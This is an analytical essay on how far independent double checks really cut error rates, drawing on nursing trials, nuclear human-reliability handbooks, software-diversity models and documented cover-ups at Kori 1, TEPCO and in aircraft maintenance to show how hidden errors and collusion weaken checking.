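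### When the first nurse says what to expect

A check is primed when the first nurse tells the second what she should find. In ISMP's example, a nurse holds up a syringe and a vial, says they are for five units of insulin, and asks a colleague to check the dose. The colleague looks for five units and is more likely to see them. In HRA terms, priming raises the dependence between the two nurses, even if the second is an excellent checker on her own.

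Most double checks in practice don't seem to be independent. Westbrook's team observed 298 nurses at a children's hospital as they gave more than 5,100 doses to over 1,500 children. Hospital policy required independent double checks for nearly 70 percent of the doses. Nurses did a fully independent check on 1 percent of those and shared information on 93 percent.

The reviewer who identified the errors was not told which doses had been double-checked. Among doses for which policy required a double check, the error rate was 72 per 100 with the check and 71 per 100 without. After adjustment, the odds of an error were 11 percent lower with the check, but the confidence interval ran from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher. A small benefit is still possible, but not the tenfold reduction that the handbook's 0.1 would imply if every error were present and visible at the time of the check. Some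 of the errors were not yet present then, though, because a nurse can set the wrong infusion rate after the colleague who did the check has left.

Double checks did better when policy left the choice to the nurses, with 29 errors per 100 doses when a dose was double-checked and 37 when it wasn't. Nearly all of these voluntary checks were primed too, so priming doesn't make a check worthless. A nurse who asks for a check because something bothers her may get more from it than one who is following a rule. The doses nurses chose to check may also have differed from the rest in other ways, which an observational study can only partly correct for.

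None of these studies directly compares primed with independent checks. The 2026 trial compared independent pairs with lone nurses, and the observational study recorded too few independent checks to analyse. Koyama and colleagues found only three studies that reported whether and how they had distinguished the two. The case against priming is based on what psychologists know about expectation and on the poor results of checks that were mostly primed.

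Nurses also leave out parts of the check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a 2025 simulation with nurses, healthcare assistants and doctors, participants performed a median of one of the seven items in the double check. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that staff could still have caught at the double check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 of them, the nurses checked the step containing the error and passed it, so in the other 15 the check never covered that step. Bell and Swain's diesel calculation used a probability of only 0.011 that the check would not happen at all. Records seldom show whether a check skipped an error or covered it and missed it, and *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a 2026 review, warns that a completed record need not mean an independent or attentive check.

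### Dependence measured in a simulator

Nuclear researchers have begun to estimate dependence from their own data. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) expresses dependence as a percentage, from 0 for zero dependence to 100 for complete dependence. THERP's low, moderate and high levels correspond to 5, 14.3 and 50 percent. Yang and Park find no documented technical basis for these figures.

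They used records of student operators raising a simulated reactor from 2 to 50 percent power, because professionals rarely made errors on such a simple simulator. For each pair of actions, they calculated how often those who failed the first also failed the second, and worked back to the degree of dependence:

degree of dependence = (P(second fails, given that the first failed) − N) / (1 − N)

N is again the probability that the second action fails independently. The eight listed pairs range from about 20 to 100 percent, all above THERP's moderate level.

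These estimates are fragile. Each rests on 12 to 16 trials, and in six of the eight pairs only one student failed both actions. All eight pairs had at least one such double failure, and a pair without any would have scored zero. Yang and Park also had to assume a value for N. They took 0.001 from SPAR-H, reasoning that earlier actions might already have affected every failure rate in their own data. But a third of the students failed step 8.4 of the start-up procedure. For the pair that ends in this step, the formula gives 53 percent with N at 0.001 and about 30 percent with N at 0.33.

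The THERP formulas have a further problem when failure rates are high. In *Human Failure Event Dependence*, Herberger and Boring (2016) point out that if one event has an overall probability of 0.7 and another 0.04, the second can occur in at most 5.7 percent of the cases where the first does. THERP's complete dependence would put that figure at 100 percent. Such a limit on the second event matters little when the first error is rare, as it usually is in a plant.

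Yang and Park then tested what affects dependence. It was about 26 percentage points lower when the two actions used different areas of the display, which gives some support to SPAR-H's use of location as a factor. Dependence was also lower when the type of task or error differed, but higher when the two actions called for different kinds of thinking, perhaps because diagnosing a problem and then acting on it is one continuous job. The six factors they tested explained 37 percent of the variation.

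In all of these pairs, the same student performed both actions. The results therefore describe how one person's failures are related, and give only indirect evidence about checking by a second person.

### The measured values beside the handbook's

ISMP's guidance cites some better results than the nursing trials. Pharmacists' checks caught 95 percent of errors in two studies, and ISMP uses that figure to argue that an independent double check can cut an error rate of 10 percent to 0.5 percent. If the check had the lone nurse's miss probability from the 2026 trial, it would cut the 10 percent rate to 3.4 percent. ISMP also cites an experiment in which a second nurse using a checklist caught 15 percent of medicines meant for another patient when the checklist had no prompt to verify the patient's identity, and 80 percent when it had one.

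The table compares these results with the nearest handbook values, which are 0.1 for one checker with written materials and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for two.

| Check | Measured miss probability | Nearest THERP value |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist checking dispensed medicines | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Second nurse, wrong patient, checklist with identity prompt | 0.20 | 0.1 |
| Second nurse, wrong patient, checklist without the prompt | 0.85 | 0.1 |
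| One nurse, various planted errors | 0.34 | 0.1 |
| Two independent nurses, various planted errors | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Two nurses, wrong vial | 0 | 0.05 |
| Two nurses, wrong dose for weight | 0.67 | 0.05 |

The handbook's 0.1 is achievable for pharmacists, but it is too low by a factor of two to eight for the nurses who checked alone. Most of the single-checker results would still fall between 0.02 and 0.5, the range given by an error factor of 5, but the result for the checklist without the prompt would not. That result suggests that having written materials matters less than whether they name what is wrong.

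A nurse checking a dose has a harder job than a technician checking a valve. She has several details to verify and sometimes a calculation to redo, while he only has to check whether one valve is open or closed, and he can do that by hand. This difference would make the nurses' figures too pessimistic for a plant. But the nurses also had more reason to stay alert, which would tend to make the figures too optimistic. They knew they were in a study, and the 2026 trial had 640 opportunities to find an error in 1,160 doses, whereas a technician whose colleagues err once in a hundred jobs will nearly always find the valve as he expects it.

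Because of these differences, an analyst can't copy the nurses' miss probabilities directly into an event tree, but can use them to test how much the answer depends on the 0.1. In the valve example, still assuming everyone tells the truth, replacing 0.1 with 0.337 and keeping moderate dependence raises the probability that the whole check fails from 0.237 to 0.44. The checking credit falls from 4.2 to 2.3, and the probability of an unrecovered error rises from about 1 in 33,000 to about 1 in 18,000.

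## What happens to the calculation when some errors are hidden?

The valve calculation has so far left out the possibility that the technician notices her error and hides it. If she hides it, she doesn't correct it, and the checker is also more likely to miss it. The values below are illustrative, except where a named study supplies them. With these values, an uncaught error is ten times as likely as in the estimate that assumes she hides nothing, and a second check of the same kind hardly helps.

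### Following an error through the tree

Let p be the probability that the technician makes the error, and s the probability that she then notices it. She hides a share h of the errors she notices and corrects the rest. The probability that a checker misses an error is q if the error is not hidden and q_h if it is.

An error can get past the checker along two paths. Either she never notices it (probability 1 − s) and the checker misses it in plain view, or she notices it and hides it (s × h) and the checker misses it in its disguise. Adding the two gives

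P(uncaught error) = p[(1 − s)q + s·h·q_h]

An analyst who assumes honesty sets h = 0, which leaves p(1 − s)q.

Suppose s = 0.8, h = 0.25, q = 0.1 and q_h = 0.9. Out of 1,000 errors, the technician notices 800, corrects 600 of them and hides 200. She never notices the other 200. The checker misses 20 of the unnoticed errors and 180 of the hidden ones, so 200 errors remain uncaught. If she had corrected everything she noticed, only 20 would have remained. The bracket in the formula is therefore 0.20 instead of 0.02, and if p is 0.01, the probability of an uncaught error is 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 5,000.

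Most of this increase comes from the disguise. Hiding doubles the number of errors that reach the checker, from 200 to 400. He would miss 40 of them if hidden errors were as easy to find as open ones, but the disguise raises that number to 200. If the checker relies on the sheet, a technician who writes "valve open" on it distorts the estimate much more than one who says nothing and leaves the valve plainly shut. If he turns the handwheel instead, q_h may be close to q whatever the technician wrote. An analyst needs to know both how people hide the error and what the checker looks at to choose a value for q_h.

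### Why another check of the same kind adds little

Now add a second checker who works in the same way. Assume that the two are independent given the type of error, meaning that once we know whether an error is open or hidden, one checker's miss tells us nothing more about the other's. Each miss probability is then squared:

(1 − s)q² + s·h·q_h² = 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.164

The honest estimate falls to 0.002, so it is now too low by a factor of 82.

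| Checks | Honest estimate of the bracket | Bracket with hidden errors | Hidden share of uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.4 | 50% |
| One | 0.02 | 0.200 | 90% |
| Two | 0.002 | 0.164 | 99% |
| Three | 0.0002 | 0.146 | 99.9% |

The first checker finds nearly all the open errors but misses nearly all the hidden ones. Of the 200 errors he misses, 180 are hidden, so the second checker misses 82 percent of the 200 even though he is just as careful. The second checker's credit is 1.2, but an analyst who assumed honesty would have given him 10. It would take 22 such checks to bring the bracket down to 0.02, the honest estimate for a single check. If the disguise were perfect (q_h = 1), no number of checks could bring the bracket below s·h, which is 0.2 here.

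### Errors that are hard for everyone

The two checkers fail together without communicating. The same thing happens in software. Engineers hoped to make critical programs safer by having separate teams write several versions, expecting that the versions would rarely fail at the same time. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why using separate teams is not enough to ensure this.

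They gave each input x a difficulty θ(x), the proportion of programmers whose version would fail on it. If two programmers work separately, the probability that both versions fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs the program might receive, this becomes

mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is what an analyst gets by assuming independence. The variance can't be negative, so joint failures are at least as common as independence predicts, and exactly as common only if every input is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.26 rather than the 0.25 that independence predicts.

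The gap is much wider when most inputs are easy and a few are hard. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a small example in which a single version fails with probability 0.0058. If two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail would be 0.0000336. The correct figure is 0.0037, about 110 times higher.

The same formula reproduces the result for the two checkers, with miss probability in place of θ. Half of the errors that reach them have a miss probability of 0.1 and half have 0.9, so the mean is 0.5 and the variance is 0.16. Both checkers miss an error with probability 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41, and multiplying by 0.4, the fraction of errors that reach them, gives 0.164 again. An analyst who measured the average miss probability correctly but treated the checkers as independent would get 0.10. Concealment adds to variance that already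 exists for other reasons, such as a confusing label that makes some errors harder than others for everyone to catch.

Experiments support the prediction for software. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini describe a test by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, published in 1986, in which 27 independently written versions of one program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the test with 48 programs written by AI coding agents and ran each on a million random inputs. On 429 of those inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from parts of the specification that were hard or ambiguous. Taking a majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387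 to 131, but if the programs had failed independently, the average trio would have failed less than once in the million inputs.

*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) provides evidence for checking too. It used data from an experiment in which computer science students looked for eight planted faults in each of two railway signalling programs, some by reading the code and others by testing the program. In one program, the code readers missed 41 percent of the faults on average, but the miss rate for individual faults ranged from zero for one fault to 78 percent for two others. Two such readings would together miss 23.5 percent of the faults, compared with 17 percent if their misses were independent. These joint figures are calculated from individual miss rates rather than observed in pairs of people, so they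 leave out any further dependence that pairing might bring.

### Checks that fail on different errors

A second check does better when it has trouble with different errors. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs developed by different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. For two methods A and B, the probability that both fail is

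mean of θ_A × mean of θ_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs. It is negative if the inputs that are hard for one are easy for the other, and joint failures are then rarer than if the methods failed independently.

For example, in the other railway program, code readers missed one fault 15 percent of the time and testers missed it 94 percent of the time, while readers missed another fault 81 percent of the time and testers missed it only 28 percent of the time. One reading and one test would leave 17.9 percent of the faults, which is better than the 25.3 percent left by two readings and the 21.7 percent expected if readers and testers missed faults independently.

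For the valve, suppose the plant replaces the second paper check with a flow test that misses one error in ten, regardless of what the technician has written. The bracket then falls from 0.20 to 0.02, rather than to 0.164 with the paper check. Even a test that misses half of all errors would bring it to 0.10, so a weak check that doesn't rely on the technician's account lowers the bracket more here than a careful one that does.

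An auditor who looks for altered records could produce a negative covariance. Suppose he misses half of the open errors but only a tenth of the hidden ones. The fraction of errors left after both the paper check and the audit is 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.028, compared with 0.06 if the two checks were independent. THERP has no level for negative dependence, although Herberger and Boring have proposed a replacement scale that includes one. An analyst would need evidence before using that level. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini saw no way to justify assuming negative covariance between program versions in a real application.

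The result also depends on how a plant combines its checkers' findings. The calculations above assume that the valve is reopened if even one checker finds it shut. If three paper checkers voted instead, the majority would miss an open error with probability 0.028 and a hidden one with probability 0.972, and the bracket would be 0.20, the same as with a single checker. Eckhardt and Lee proved that voting does not help when difficulty is spread symmetrically around one half, as it is in this example. On errors that most checkers miss, a vote does worse than a single checker, because the majority overrules the one who found the error.

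### When the checker joins in

So far the checker has reported everything he finds. Let c be the probability that he finds an error and passes it anyway, perhaps to protect a colleague. For an open error, the probability that the check passes it becomes

q + (1 − q)c = c + (1 − c)q

THERP's dependence formulas have the same form, with c as their fixed part, so the same ceiling on the credit applies. If checkers cover up one error in ten, the credit for the check can't exceed 10, however well they spot errors.

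Collusion weakens a check most when the check is otherwise good. With c = 0.1, the probability that the checker passes an open error nearly doubles, from 0.1 to 0.19, but for a hidden error it rises only from 0.9 to 0.91. The bracket rises from 0.02 to 0.038 if the technician corrects everything she notices, and from 0.20 to 0.22 if she hides a quarter of it, because the checker was already missing most of the hidden errors.

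With two checkers, the result depends on whether they decide separately what to hide. If each independently covers up a tenth of what he finds, both pass an open error with probability 0.19² = 0.036. If they work as a crew that agrees to hide one error in ten, the probability is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, and adding more checkers from the same crew cannot bring it below 0.1. The crew is another case of Eckhardt and Lee's variance, since every checker in it has a miss probability of 1 for the errors the crew has agreed to hide.

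Collusion can also defeat the flow test. A meter reading is independent evidence only if the person who records it has no part in the cover-up. If the technician's friend runs the test alone and records the flow, the analyst has to apply c to the test as well.

### How a false pass can cancel later checks

A checker who misses an error also leaves a record that the valve is fine. Because of that record, a supervisor short of time may skip the flow test, or the operator may run the test but explain away a low reading.

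Let k be the probability that a pass on the paper check leads the plant to drop the flow test. The test, if it goes ahead, misses one error in ten of either kind. The bracket is then

0.20 × [k + (1 − k) × 0.1]

If k is zero, this gives 0.02. If the plant always drops the test after a pass, it gives 0.20. With no paper check, 0.4 of the errors would go straight to the test, which would leave 0.04. The paper check therefore increases the chance of an uncaught error if a pass cancels the test more than one time in nine, and at worst makes it five times as high.

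An analyst who assumed honesty would miss this. With h = 0, the paper check alone leaves 0.02 and the flow test alone also leaves 0.02, so swapping one for the other appears to make no difference. The plant might reasonably decide to drop the test whenever the paperwork is in order, which is dangerous only when some of the paperwork is false.

The value of k is invented, but the mechanism has support in the literature on dependence. Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, argue that dependence arises when a mistaken picture of the situation persists from one action to the next. People fit new information into their existing picture and revise that picture only when the information is strong enough. A false pass supports the wrong picture, so a later signal has to be stronger to overturn it.

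Whaley and Kelly also consider a shutdown in which operators disbelieve instruments that show the reactor losing coolant. When the level falls far enough, the pumps begin to cavitate (vapour bubbles form in them) and alarms go off. Whaley and Kelly judge that the alarms would force the crew to think again, so they assign zero dependence between the earlier misdiagnosis and the later response. A signature on a checklist does not stop a pump from cavitating, but it can persuade someone to cancel a test that a person has to start.

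### Is concealment too rare to matter?

An analyst could accept all of this and still leave concealment out, on the grounds that people seldom hide errors. The formula shows how seldom that would have to be. Hidden errors make up more than half of the uncaught total when

s·h > (1 − s) × q / q_h

With the illustrative values, the threshold is s·h = 0.022, which means hiding one in 36 noticed errors. If p is 0.01, one error is hidden in every 4,500 jobs. A supervisor could go a whole career without seeing a case and reasonably call concealment rare.

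Each further check of the same kind divides the threshold by nine, because it removes nine-tenths of the open errors but only a tenth of the hidden ones.

| Conditions | Threshold for s·h | Noticed errors hidden at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One check (s = 0.8, q = 0.1, q_h = 0.9) | 0.022 | 1 in 36 |
| Two checks | 0.0025 | 1 in 324 |
| Three checks | 0.00027 | 1 in 2,900 |
| One check, with the lone nurses' q of 0.337 | 0.075 | 1 in 11 |
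| One check, but she notices only a quarter of her errors | 0.083 | 1 in 3 |

The objection is more convincing in the last two rows. Where ordinary checking is poor, many open errors already get through, so concealment has to be fairly common for hidden errors to outnumber them. The same is true where people seldom notice their errors and so have little to hide. Allwood's results suggest that people seldom notice skipped steps, such as a forgotten valve, so in this job plain forgetting may well account for most of the valves left shut after a single check. The threshold is also high when the technician stays silent about an error but does not disguise it. If q_h equals q, she would have to hide a quarter of the errors she notices.

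At the threshold the true probability is twice the honest estimate, which is a small difference in a field whose handbook gives many of its entries an error factor of 5. The honest estimate would be wrong by a factor of 5 if she hid one in nine of the errors she noticed with one check in place, or about one in 80 with two. Ignoring concealment is therefore hardest to justify in systems with several good checks, where the honest estimate is lowest and the plant relies on it most.

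The lack of a figure for h doesn't show that h is small. Gertman, Blackman and colleagues (1992) met the same difficulty in *INTENT* with errors that result from decisions. Risk assessments usually left these errors out because analysts found them hard to postulate and had no method for estimating their probabilities from existing data. Gertman and colleagues concluded that leaving them out led analysts to underestimate the human contribution to risk.

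### Does complete dependence already cover the case?

An analyst worried about concealment could choose THERP's complete dependence and give the check no credit. In the running example, this gives the correct value of 0.20 for the bracket, because the technician corrects 80 percent of her errors and the checker catches none of the rest.

The match is a coincidence, because if she hides half of the errors she notices instead of a quarter, the bracket rises to 0.38, while complete dependence still gives 0.20. The dependence formulas change only the checker's branch of the tree, but concealment also removes some of her self-correction. To be sure the estimate isn't too low, the analyst would also have to remove the credit for self-correction and use p itself.

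That would be safe but of little use for planning. It would give no credit to a flow test that cuts uncaught errors tenfold, so a plant would have no reason to prefer the test to another signature. The formula with h and q_h distinguishes the two, but both inputs are hard to estimate.

An analyst also probably wouldn't choose complete dependence. If someone from a different crew reads the falsified sheet a week later, SPAR-H's questions about crew, time, place and cues would lead the analyst to rate the dependence as low. That raises the checker's 0.1 to 0.145 and gives a bracket of 0.029, about a seventh of the true figure.

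Whaley and Kelly's advice on causes would lead to the same conclusion. They say that after a slip or lapse the operator still understands the situation correctly, so a later error is no more likely than before. A technician who hides a slip does understand the situation correctly, but the checker misunderstands it because of what she wrote.

An analyst who wants to stay within THERP can approximate the bracket's true value of 0.20 by lowering the technician's self-correction from 0.8 to 0.6 and choosing high dependence for the checker. Then 0.4 of the errors reach the checker, who misses them with probability 0.55, so the bracket is 0.22. This works for one paper check with these inputs, and the analyst still needs an estimate of h to know how far to lower the self-correction.

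### What reported events leave out

Plants could try to estimate how much credit recovery and checking deserve by counting the errors in their own records that people recovered from. Those counts omit the hidden errors that nobody found, so they make checking look better than it is.

In the earlier example of 1,000 errors, the checker faces 400. He catches 180 open errors and 20 hidden ones, and misses 20 open and 180 hidden. If the 20 open errors he missed are later discovered and recorded, but the 180 hidden ones never are, the records contain 220 errors, of which he caught 200. His miss probability then appears to be 0.09, when it is actually 0.5. The apparent figure is slightly below the handbook's 0.1 because the 20 hidden errors he caught are recorded as successes. An analyst comparing the records with the handbook would take them as confirmation of its figure.

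Successful recoveries also go unreported, which biases the estimate in the opposite direction. Operators at a Dutch chemical plant, where a well-used reporting system guaranteed freedom from punishment, reported plenty of near misses but almost none that began with their own errors. To find out why, van der Schaaf and Kanse asked one shift to keep confidential diaries (*Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting*). Over 15 working days, 21 operators logged 33 recoveries from their own errors and said they would have reported only three of them. Their reasons were mostly that they had put things right, no consequences remained, there was nothing to learn, or the system wasn't meant for such events. None mentioned fear or shame, although some managers and safety staff had expected them to.

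This is good evidence that people can leave errors unreported without meaning to conceal anything. It is weaker evidence of how often operators conceal errors, because the diary form covered only errors they had already recovered from. An operator who had left a valve shut and decided to keep quiet about it had no reason to fill in the form.

The two gaps in the data can cancel each other out. The table applies the diary study's reporting rate, 3 in 33, to self-corrections in two imaginary plants. It assumes that staff report every error the checker catches and every open error he misses.

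| Per 1,000 errors | Nobody hides errors | Staff hide a quarter of the errors they notice |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected by the person who made them | 800 | 600 |
| Caught by the checker | 180 | 200 |
| Uncaught, open | 20 | 20 |
| Uncaught, hidden | 0 | 180 |
| True recovery rate | 98% | 80% |
| Self-corrections reported | 73 | 55 |
| Recovery rate in the reports | 92.7% | 92.7% |

One plant has ten times as many uncaught errors as the other, but their reports show the same recovery rate. The reports also contain almost the same number of errors, 273 and 275, so counting them doesn't distinguish the plants either. The exact match in recovery rates depends on the chosen values. But an analyst who sees 92.7 percent in a plant's reports can't tell whether that rate is too low or too high without other information about h.

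Planting errors, as the nursing researchers did, avoids part of this problem because the experimenter knows how many errors there were to find, and so can estimate q soundly. To estimate q_h the same way, the experimenter would have to disguise the planted errors as a frightened colleague might. Even then, the experiment would not show how often real colleagues disguise their errors, however many were planted.

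## What have cover-ups in maintenance shown about checks?

Surveys of aircraft maintenance engineers give some idea of how often people skip a check or leave an error out of the record. In September 1998, Australia's air safety investigators sent a questionnaire to 4,600 licensed engineers, and 1,359 replied, or about 29 percent. In *Aircraft Maintenance Safety Survey*, Hobbs and Williamson report the answers for 48 shortcuts and mistakes. The engineers said how often they had done each one "at work in the last year or so". Five of the 48 directly concern checks and records.

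| What the engineer did | Never | Very rarely | Occasionally | Often or very often | At least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped a required functional check or engine run for lack of time | 66.0% | 20.9% | 8.4% | 1.5% | 30.8% |
| Signed off a task before it was complete | 66.3% | 24.0% | 7.1% | 1.6% | 32.7% |
| Signed a job for someone else without checking it | 39.5% | 27.7% | 19.7% | 10.7% | 58.1% |
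| Corrected another engineer's error without recording it, to keep them out of trouble | 33.2% | 35.9% | 23.7% | 3.8% | 63.4% |
| Disconnected a part to make a job easier and did not record it | 25.2% | 35.8% | 27.5% | 8.9% | 72.2% |

The remaining engineers answered "not relevant".

The first row matters most for the valve calculation, where the flow test was the only check that a false signature could not affect. Nearly a third of these engineers had skipped a test of that sort at least once. ATSB (2001), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's analysis of the survey, describes an engineer who forgot to fill an engine's oil tank and then decided not to run the engine before departure because time was short. The engine needed extensive repairs. An analyst would have been wrong to treat the lapse and the skipped test as independent, because the same hurried person was responsible for both.

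Another engineer described signing for colleagues on the shifts before and after. One of them had loosened a panel to look behind it and not refastened it. By then the access stands were gone and the panel looked secure from the ground, so the engineer signed without touching it. A second engineer and the pilot also missed the loose panel before the flight, and it was gone when the aircraft landed.

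Quietly correcting a colleague's error is different, because the aircraft ends up in the right state. The 63 percent figure for people who had done this therefore can't be used to estimate how often a checker finds an error and lets it through. Their corrections did keep the errors out of the data and leave repairs that no inspector knew about.

Some people who hide their own errors also correct them. In one report to the ATSB, an engineer unplugged a connector, which the manual did not allow, and left a work stand beside it as a reminder. Someone moved the stand. The engineer remembered the connector only after getting home, and had the error put right through a discreet phone call to a colleague. In the hidden-error formula, h should therefore count only the errors that people hide and leave uncorrected.

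### Why they did it

The question specified that the silent correction was made to keep the colleague out of trouble, so anyone who admitted to it also accepted that motive. The ATSB blames a culture in which some employers imposed financial and other penalties even for honest mistakes. Engineers had officially reported 88 percent of the events that damaged an aircraft, but only half of the less serious ones, such as errors that someone caught and corrected. As at the Dutch chemical plant, successful recoveries were missing from the records, although nobody at the plant mentioned fear.

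Skipped steps had more to do with time. The ATSB found that shortcuts were most closely associated with pressure, and Hobbs and Williamson report that 69 percent of respondents thought it was sometimes necessary to bend the rules to get the job done. Only 38 percent believed their management discouraged shortcuts. A 2008 overview from the ATSB cites a European study in which 34 percent of engineers said they had departed from the formal procedure on their most recent task. Their most common reasons were an easier or quicker way of doing the task, or an unclear procedure. A good deal of inaccurate paperwork probably comes from convenience rather than from a wish to hide an error.

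Fear is more prominent in a recent survey about reporting other people's conduct. Lam and Chan (2023), in *Technicians' Attitudes to Report Unsafe Practices in Aircraft Maintenance*, analysed replies from 62 technicians at two large maintenance companies in the Asia-Pacific region. Thirty-eight of them (61 percent) had known of an unsafe practice and not reported it. Of those 38, 20 gave fear of retaliation as the main reason, eight expected nothing to come of a report, five thought it was none of their business, and two said they did not know how to report.

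These percentages are the share of people who did something at least once, not the share of errors they hid. Suppose each Australian engineer signed 1,000 tasks a year, and the third who admitted to signing early did so twice. About one signature in 1,500 would then be early. With the illustrative values used for the valve, hidden errors make up half of all uncaught errors once staff hide one error per 4,500 jobs. The early signatures would reach that level if one in three of them covered an error that nobody went back to correct. We can't tell from the survey whether the true share is one in three or one in 300. Only 29 percent of those surveyed replied, and they may have been more candid or more aggrieved than their colleagues.

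### Kori 1

On 9 February 2012 the Kori 1 reactor in South Korea, which was shut down for refuelling, lost all electrical power for 12 minutes. *Kori 1 SBO and Maintenance Rule in Korea* (Kim and Kang, 2012) traces the blackout partly to the work schedule. During the previous refuelling, the plant had always kept at least two sources of power available. This time a worker tested a protective relay while much of the supply was out for maintenance, and his mistake cut the connection to the grid. The standby diesel generator then failed to start because of a fault in its air supply.

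Staff restored grid power quickly, but the reactor went without shutdown cooling for 19 minutes. The coolant warmed from 37 to 58°C and nobody was exposed to radiation, according to the official event description in Laka Foundation's *Loss of shutdown cooling due to station blackout during refueling outage*. The event was rated level 2 on the seven-level international scale.

The law required the plant to report the blackout at once. According to World Nuclear News' *Safety culture questions after loss of power at Kori 1* (2012), the manager decided not to and deleted records of it. The regulator reported that he was under pressure to keep a perfectly clean record because Kori 1 had recently become the first South Korean reactor to have its licence extended. Prosecutors later indicted five senior engineers. According to The Korea Times' *5 engineers indicted for attempting to cover up blackout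 at nuclear plant* (2012), prosecutors said the five met in the main control room shortly after the blackout and agreed to hide it, expecting disciplinary action and public criticism.

The prosecutors also said the engineers left the failed generator unrepaired until 13 February, because repairing it would have revealed the blackout. When the plant began moving nuclear fuel on 10 February, the other main generator was still out for maintenance, so the plant had no working emergency diesel of the kind its rules required.

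The valve example understates the problem. Kori's staff corrected the original failure in 12 minutes, so a count of hidden errors left uncorrected would exclude it. But they couldn't explain why the generator needed work without revealing the blackout, so hiding the blackout meant leaving the generator unrepaired. For those four days, the probability that the generator would fail to start was close to 1, whatever its maintenance history suggested. An analyst would therefore have to trace the effects of the cover-up through other parts of the event tree.

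Several people were in a position to discover the blackout. The International Atomic Energy Agency sent a team in June, and IAEA (2012) lists the failure of the plant's internal oversight to reveal the blackout as a contributing cause. *Korean nuclear plant systematically covered up power glitch* (Nakano) reports that an official seconded to the plant by the regulator knew nothing about it for more than a month. More checks by the same crew would not have helped, because its senior members had agreed on what to hide. An outsider who tried to start the generator would probably have found the fault, even with the records deleted.

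A member of Busan's city assembly heard about the blackout by chance during a conversation in a restaurant and began asking questions. The plant reported it in March.

### TEPCO's crack records

In August 2002 Japan's nuclear regulator announced that it had evidence of falsified inspection records from the late 1980s to the early 1990s at three plants run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The Japan Times' *Koizumi, Hiranuma blast Tepco over alleged nuclear hazard coverup* (2002) reports that TEPCO had submitted a list of 29 suspect records about cracks or signs of cracks in 13 reactors.

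Two weeks later, the regulator had found no problem with 14 of the 29 records. The allegations about those 14 reflected a difference of technical opinion between TEPCO and General Electric (GE), whose subsidiary had carried out the inspections. In the rest of the preliminary grading, reported in The Japan Times' *Agency named Tepco informant* (2002), five records involved neglect or falsified results, four showed a poor attitude to safety, and six might involve a failure to meet technical requirements. The most serious cases included cracks in the core shrouds (the steel cylinders around the fuel) of five reactors.

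The cover-ups often used simple methods. TEPCO's own list of cases includes an inspection report whose Japanese version omitted the signs of cracks mentioned in the English version. In another case, TEPCO told the ministry about cracks in 1997 but gave a false date for when it had found them.

The inspections had therefore found cracks in the steel, and the failure came afterwards. GE's inspectors reported to TEPCO, which decided what to pass on to the ministry. Evidence is no longer independent once the company under inspection can select or edit it. The ministry had little other evidence, because the system relied on the utilities themselves for equipment that the ministry did not class as relevant to safety.

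The oldest records stayed hidden for more than a decade. Modern Power Systems' *More utilities drawn into inspection scandal* reports that the person who exposed them, who worked for TEPCO's consultant, told the ministry in mid-2000, two years before the public knew. One source told the magazine that the ministry did not ask GE about concealed findings until November 2001. GE then supplied copies of inspection documents that TEPCO had kept for only a year. Without a second set of papers outside TEPCO's control, investigators would have had much less to compare with the official reports.

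### A pump test staged for an inspector

TEPCO also evaded a test in front of a government inspector, which ought to be a much stronger check than reading a report. Dawn's *Japan firm admits it falsified data at N-plants* reports that an emergency cooling pump at the company's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant failed during a government inspection in 1992, and that the company faked the test. This came to light only years later, when the ministry ordered TEPCO to review its data after other falsified figures were discovered. By then, the three-year limit on prosecution had passed.

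A functional test deserves hardly more credit than a signature when the company under inspection runs the pump and controls what the inspector sees. An inspector who measured the flow with his own instrument would have been much harder to deceive.

Parts can also come with false documents. *South Korea's 'nuclear mafia'* (Green, 2017), an article in an anti-nuclear newsletter, describes a scandal that broke in November 2012 over fake safety certificates for reactor parts, along with substandard parts and bribery. A buyer who checks a part only by reading its certificate relies entirely on whoever issued the certificate.

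### Why the exposed cases give no rate

None of these deceptions ended because a routine check found it. That doesn't show that routine checks nearly always miss concealed errors, because the known cases are the ones that stayed hidden long enough to become scandals and then came out. A false entry that a checker catches the same afternoon rarely reaches a newspaper, and one that nobody catches is never recorded as false.

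Exposed cases can't be used to estimate how often staff conceal errors, or the probability that a check misses a hidden error. Nobody knows how many other blackouts, cracks or failed pumps staff hid successfully, or how many errors they noticed and reported properly. The cases can show an analyst which checks depended on the same source, and what people with a motive to hide errors did as a result.

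### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of a Boeing 737-9 as Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening where some versions of the aircraft have an emergency exit, and the four bolts that should have held this one in place were missing. *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug*, the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, lists among the safety issues that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug without creating the required removal record.

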